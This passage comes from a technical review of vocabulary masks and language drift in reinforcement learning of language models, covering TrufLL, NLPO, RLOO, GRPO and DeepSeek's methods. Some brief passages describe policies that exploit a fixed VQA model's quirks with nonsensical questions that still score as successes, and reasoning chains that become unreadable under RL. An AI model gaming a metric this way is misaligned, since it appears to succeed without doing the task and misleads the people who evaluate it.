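The ratings also conflict with the automatic scores. The two versions of TrufLL have almost the same task score, yet participants ranked the Task-LM version's language last. It lost to the KL baseline, 32 percent to 68, although the baseline's task score was much lower. The Task-LM version's questions include "How many surf worthy are here?" and "Which item has more aggressive up their legs?" The task score can't detect this problem because the VQA model answers even nonsensical questions.

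### Whether TrufLL avoids drift

The study can't show that TrufLL avoids drift, because Pretrain + RL, the model trained in the usual way, didn't drift badly. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, did rise from 24 to 50 under the external language model. But participants ranked its language first of the five, and chose it over the purely supervised policy 58 percent of the time. Its reward hardly changed during training, so it had little occasion to drift. SIL's smaller human study, with 22 people, did include a badly drifted model. Participants who could see the French source preferred SIL's English to that model's in 88 percent of comparisons.

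Pretrain + RL showed one possible sign of drift, in its grounding. Participants preferred the questions from before RL, 66 percent to 34, although RL had slightly raised the task score. Reward training may have made the questions better for the VQA model but worse for people, as in pragmatic drift. The evidence is weak, however, because word overlap with the reference questions rose slightly over the same training.

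The mask limits structural drift, and the limit can be calculated from its threshold. With GPT-2, a word needed a probability above 0.0075 to pass. If every word in a question clears that threshold, the question's perplexity under GPT-2, given the same prompt, can't exceed 1/0.0075, or about 133. That rules out the kind of gibberish that PPO produced without a mask, which had a perplexity of around a million, but not a rise from 24 to 50. The mask also checks one word at a time, given the words before it, so a policy can still produce a strange question from individually acceptable words.

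Semantic and pragmatic drift are harder to prevent this way. For a photograph of a black cat, TrufLL (Ext-LM) generated "What color can these cats look like in real life?" The VQA model answered "black", so the question counted as a success. A person would find it odd, but neither the mask nor the reward favors "What color is the cat?" over it.

The paper's appendix prints the first 15 VQAv2 questions from each model, and many of TrufLL's barely relate to the picture. "What was that?" appears three times, for a Harry Potter book, a horse and a helmet. For a red fire hydrant, the policy generated "What color will your feet color look?" It produced "What color of clothing did he get?" for both a black umbrella and a girl's blue pants. All four questions generated for a color answer are about color, and all three generated for a number begin with "How many". The policy seems to have learned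 to match the kind of question to the answer, but not to the contents of the photograph. Fifteen samples is a small number, but they are consistent with the low grounding ratings.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when a language model was the only constraint, as the syntax was reasonable but the meaning was unreliable. TrufLL has one advantage over their game: its VQA model stays fixed, so the policy and the VQA model can't develop a private code together. The policy can still adapt to the VQA model's quirks. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained a speaker against a fixed listener, with a KL penalty, the speaker succeeded 81 percent of the time with that listener and 75 percent with people. This 6-point gap was smaller than the 10-point gap they found when the listener trained alongside the speaker.

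### Drift in reasoning models

Drift became a practical concern again when developers began using RL to train large language models to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model made by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without supervised examples of reasoning. R1-Zero wrote out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and the format was right. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

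Training included a weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed change within each interval but didn't keep the model close to its original language over the full 10,400 steps.

For R1, its successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward during RL:

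language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The reward is 0.9 if 180 of 200 words are in English, the target language. DeepSeek tested how the reward affected the performance of a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Results were comparable on mathematics and slightly worse on coding, a loss the company accepted for the sake of readability. Like TrufLL's mask, this reward deals with only part of the problem, since a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still make no sense.

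Language mixing may not be drift. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, point out that bilingual people also switch languages. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found a more serious change during RL, in which reasoning in other languages reverted to the language that dominated pretraining and performance in low-resource languages fell severely.

Sullivan and Koller also offer a mathematical account. They define drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, averaged over prompts:

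drift(π) = average over prompts x of KL( human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

This measure of drift puts the human distribution first, so drift grows when a model gives very little probability to text that people would write. They prove that supervised training on a fixed dataset limits drift, while RL that rewards only correct answers does not. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that making reasoning readable may therefore require some loss of performance.

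That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports, because the definition of drift covers the reasoning and the answer together. A model could reason in plain English and still drift without limit as it became more certain of the right answer, because the probability of the wrong answers that people sometimes give would approach zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they still count this as drift. The definition also doesn't suit a masked policy like TrufLL's, because blocking a single word that a person might have used makes the divergence infinite, however natural the remaining text is.

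Sullivan and Koller's experiments test readability more directly. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, with RL and with supervised learning, and had other models read part of the reasoning and guess the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after RL than after supervised training. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. They therefore propose that drift arises when RL has to teach a model something new. The support for this idea is limited because it comes from one dataset and one model that didn't drift, and the readers were small language models, not people.

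Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, which found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write passages that look like nonsense, and that they perform considerably worse when those passages are deleted. If a model relies on such text to reach its answers, training it to write readably could cause a larger loss in performance than the small one DeepSeek measured.

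## Restricted vocabularies in later reinforcement learning of language models

TrufLL's mask gave an untrained policy a realistic chance of writing a sensible question. Most policies that researchers now train with RL are large pretrained models, which write fluently before RL begins. Their need for a mask is less obvious, but researchers have used masks on them for several reasons. Two of the papers below cite TrufLL, though neither bases its method on TrufLL's. The other masks resemble TrufLL's but have no documented connection to it.

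### Large vocabularies after pretraining

*Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022) provided some evidence that a large vocabulary hinders RL even after supervised training. Its models translated German, Czech, Russian and Turkish into English. They learned first from human translations and then by RL, with BLEU as the reward. One set of models chose among 17,000 to 31,000 English tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other among 1,000. RL added an average of 0.3 BLEU points with the large vocabulary and 1.2 with the small one.

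The small-vocabulary models started so far behind that they still scored lower after RL. Translating from German, they reached 23.23, against 25.67 for the large-vocabulary models. RL improved models more when there were fewer actions to choose from, but part of the difference may be because weaker models have more room to improve. Yehudai and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work on large action spaces in text generation, although TrufLL's preprint had come out in 2021.

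In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues suspected that large vocabularies were a core reason reinforcement learning on language models was unstable. Their method, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), adds a mask to PPO. They name TrufLL among earlier attempts to shrink the action space, but credit the idea behind NLPO to other papers on eliminating actions and masking invalid ones.

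NLPO's mask comes from the policy itself. The algorithm keeps a copy of the policy and refreshes it only once every fixed number of updates. Each token is chosen in three steps:

1. The copy assigns a probability to every token, given the prompt and the text so far.
2. Top-p truncation, with p at 0.9, keeps the most likely tokens.
3. The current policy samples from those tokens only.

PPO then updates the current policy, with a KL penalty toward the original pretrained model. Between refreshes of the copy, training can change the policy's relative probabilities for the tokens that are likely under the copy, but the policy can't sample any others.

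This mask could not replace TrufLL's truncation, because an untrained policy spreads its probability almost evenly, so top-p at 0.9 would keep about 90 percent of the vocabulary. Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that the mask will remove the wrong tokens if the initial policy has learned nothing about the language of the task.

They tested variants of NLPO on a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The model had to continue film reviews, and a classifier rewarded it for positive text.

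| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO, p = 0.9 | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| NLPO, p = 0.5 | 0.588 | 32.4 |
| NLPO, p = 0.1 | 0.579 | 32.5 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

NLPO's mask improved the sentiment score by only 0.009 over PPO and left perplexity unchanged. Tighter masks lowered the score. Removing the KL penalty raised the score far more but made the text less natural, with or without the mask. In this experiment, the KL penalty was therefore the main thing preserving the model's language. A likely reason is that NLPO's mask comes from successive copies of the policy, so it drifts when the policy does. TrufLL's mask comes from a model that never changes, so it keeps limiting odd wording throughout training.

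NLPO did better in the broader comparison, which covered seven tasks, including summarization, translation and dialogue. When supervised training came first, NLPO beat PPO on all seven by automatic measures and on all five that people rated for quality and fluency. The film-review sentiment score alone was slightly higher for PPO, 0.626 to 0.620. In the human ratings overall, adding NLPO after supervised training improved on supervised training alone, but adding PPO did not. The models in the main comparisons had at most 220 million parameters, which was small even for 2022.

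### A policy that narrows its own choices

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), which Pietquin co-wrote, argues that large vocabularies matter much less once a policy has been pretrained. It examined a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens after supervised training. After the first token of a response, the model put about 60 percent of its probability on a single token at each step and more than 90 percent on the top 16. By comparison, TrufLL's masks on CLEVR left between three and ten words. A pretrained policy therefore has something like a truncated vocabulary, although it can still produce the other tokens.

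Ahmadian and colleagues cite "Martin et al., 2022", which their bibliography identifies as the TrufLL paper, among evidence that REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, fails with large action spaces. They respond that this evidence comes from policies with random or weak starting points. TrufLL is an odd example for REINFORCE because its experiments used PPO, though they do show that PPO also fails when an untrained policy must choose from 14,810 words.

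The two papers are compatible. TrufLL assumes that an untrained policy needs help with a large vocabulary, and *Back to Basics* argues that pretraining already provides that help. *Back to Basics* doesn't test adding a mask to a pretrained policy, so it leaves open whether one could still be useful.

#### REINFORCE and RLOO

REINFORCE dates from 1992. *Back to Basics* applies it to a whole response at once, as if the response were a single action. The policy writes a response y to a prompt x and receives a reward R, which here includes a KL penalty. Training then moves the policy's weights in the direction

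(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the response more likely. The baseline b is a typical reward, so R − b serves as the advantage of the whole response. In the simplest version, b is the average of the rewards seen so far in training.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) needs several responses to the same prompt. Each response's baseline is the average reward of the other responses. Suppose four responses earn 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first has a baseline of 0.33, so its advantage is 0.67. The second has a baseline of 0.5 and an advantage of zero. The last two have advantages of −0.27 and −0.40. Leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate correct on average.

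RLOO omits PPO's clipping and the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. In preliminary experiments with PPO, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average, and that removing it helped slightly if anything. The search over settings for TrufLL had led to very tight clipping, at 0.01 and 0.02. This fits the idea that a policy with random weights is much less stable, though the tasks and models differ in many other ways.

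#### Results against PPO

The main experiments used two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and answering users (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, or HH). GPT-4 compared each model's output with a reference from the dataset. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's output. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without RL.

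| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. REINFORCE with one response also beat PPO in every column, so sampling several responses doesn't fully explain the gap.

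The 32-point gap on Llama probably exaggerates PPO's weakness. PPO's responses there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, and GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful. Responses that short suggest the PPO run went wrong, and better tuning might have fixed it. The researchers tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. They also acknowledge that they didn't check GPT-4's preferences against people's, or study whether the policies exploited flaws in the reward model.

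Ramamurthy and colleagues had reached nearly opposite conclusions two years earlier. They left REINFORCE out of their experiments because earlier studies had found PPO superior. In their tests, giving every token equal credit for the final reward, much as REINFORCE does, also made PPO's language less natural, raising its perplexity on film reviews from 33.8 to 41.0. Their GPT-2 was about a sixtieth the size of the Llama model, so it may have been the kind of weak starting point that *Back to Basics* excludes.

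Later work has mostly followed *Back to Basics* in dropping the second network. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that methods without one now dominate, although some researchers argue that such a network helps on long tasks. A leading example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that GRPO and RLOO compute very similar advantages. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average reward, including that response, from each response's reward. With 16 responses, RLOO's advantage is exactly 16/15 of GRPO's if GRPO skips its usual division by the standard deviation.

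However, GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, so the field has not followed *Back to Basics* on that point. KL penalties have become less common, and Lambert notes that many programs for training reasoning models turn them off.

### Rare tokens as a source of instability

Even a policy that puts 90 percent of its probability on 16 tokens samples another token about once every ten steps. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens per response, so it will pick hundreds of less likely ones, some of them very unlikely. Two recent methods use masks to keep the least likely tokens out of training.

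#### DeepSeek's sampling mask

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model trained with GRPO on responses generated with top-p or top-k truncation, which keeps extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets. If the training step uses the full vocabulary, it has the same mismatch as TrufLL's off-policy variant, though a much milder one. For example, when the allowed tokens hold 0.9 of the policy's probability, the ratio of a token's full-vocabulary probability to its truncated probability starts at 0.9 instead of 1. TrufLL's ratio could start near 0.01 on VQAv2.

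DeepSeek's solution, Keep Sampling Mask, saves the set of allowed tokens at every step and applies the same set to the policy during training. The ratio then starts at 1. TrufLL's main version avoids the mismatch in the same way, by sampling from and training the same truncated policy. The description of DeepSeek's mask doesn't mention TrufLL or any other earlier method.

DeepSeek reports that combining the mask with top-p sampling preserved language consistency during RL. It gives no figures for this, and the training also included a language-consistency reward, so it is unclear how much the mask contributed.

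#### Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning

*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) removes rare tokens because of a mismatch between two programs used in training. RL systems usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another, built for precision. The programs use the same weights but round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As a result, the policy being updated differs slightly from the one that generated the text.

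The researchers model this as a small error in each logit, of at most δ. They show that, for small errors, the two programs' log-probabilities for a token with probability p differ by at most about

2δ(1 − p)

With δ at 0.01, the limit is 0.002 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and almost 0.02 for one with a probability of 0.001. The fast program is more likely to pick a token if it overestimates that token's probability, so the rare tokens in a response tend to be overestimated, and over a long response the errors add up rather than cancel out. If a hundred tokens are each overestimated by 0.02 in log-probability, the estimated probability of the whole response is too high by a factor of e², or about 7.

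Their mask uses a rule called min-p, which keeps a token only if

π(token) ≥ ρ · π(most likely token)

They set ρ to e⁻¹³, or about 1 in 440,000. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, the cutoff is about 1.4 in a million. TrufLL's cutoff with GPT-2 was 0.0075, more than 5,000 times as high. The fast program applies the min-p rule to its own probabilities when sampling, and the training program applies it to its own when computing the update. If the fast program samples a token that the training program's mask excludes, the response gets a weight of zero.

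The mathematics doesn't fully justify this cutoff, so the case for removing only the very rarest tokens depends on the experiments. With δ at 0.01, the limit on the error is 0.018 for a token with a probability of 0.1, and it never exceeds 0.02 however rare the token is. By this measure, one-in-a-million tokens are hardly worse than fairly common ones. Li and colleagues describe the error for rare tokens as unbounded in their conclusion, which contradicts their own result.

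They also show that the mask can change the expected reward by at most the maximum reward times the number of tokens times the largest share of probability that the mask removes at any step. Their responses could run to 16,384 tokens, with a maximum reward of 1, so this bound is uninformative if the mask removes more than 0.006 percent of the probability at even one step. The actual change is probably far smaller, since the mask usually removes almost nothing.

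The experiments trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, using RLOO with 16 responses per problem. Without correction, the two programs' probabilities diverged early and training collapsed. An existing correction that caps the weights of mismatched tokens left a persistent mismatch, while pruning kept training stable. The best results came from combining pruning with another existing correction, masked importance sampling. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, this combination did 26.55 percent better than uncorrected RLOO at its peak. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of pruning, and the evidence comes from one model and one training dataset.

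The collapse also limits how far the findings of *Back to Basics* extend. Plain RLOO worked well there on responses of about 60 tokens, but tiny errors can accumulate far more over thousands of tokens. Li and colleagues cite *Back to Basics*, part of Pietquin's later research, as their source for RLOO, but they don't cite TrufLL or NLPO.

### The full vocabulary as the default

According to Yang and colleagues, the usual practice in 2026 is to leave the whole vocabulary available (128,000 tokens for Llama 3) and rely on the reward to steer the model. The restricted vocabularies they discuss mostly enforce a grammar or a fixed format. For example, a mask can prevent a model from calling a software function that doesn't exist. As in TrufLL, the restriction comes from outside the policy, but it allows the tokens that are valid rather than those to which a language model assigns high probability.

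The next table compares the four masks based on probabilities. TrufLL's mask is the only one that comes from a separate model and the only one designed for a policy that starts from random weights.

| Method | Whose probabilities set the mask | In sampling | In the gradient | At test time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrufLL | A separate, fixed language model | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the basic version | Make the search manageable for an untrained policy |
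| NLPO | A periodically refreshed copy of the policy | Yes | Not in the printed objective | Described for training only | Stabilize PPO on a pretrained model |
| DeepSeek's sampling mask | The policy that generated the response | Yes | Yes, with the saved mask | Described for training only | Exclude very unlikely tokens without a mismatch in training |
| Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning | The current policy, as each program computes it | Yes | Yes, with a recomputed mask | Described for training only | Exclude rare tokens whose probabilities the two programs compute differently |
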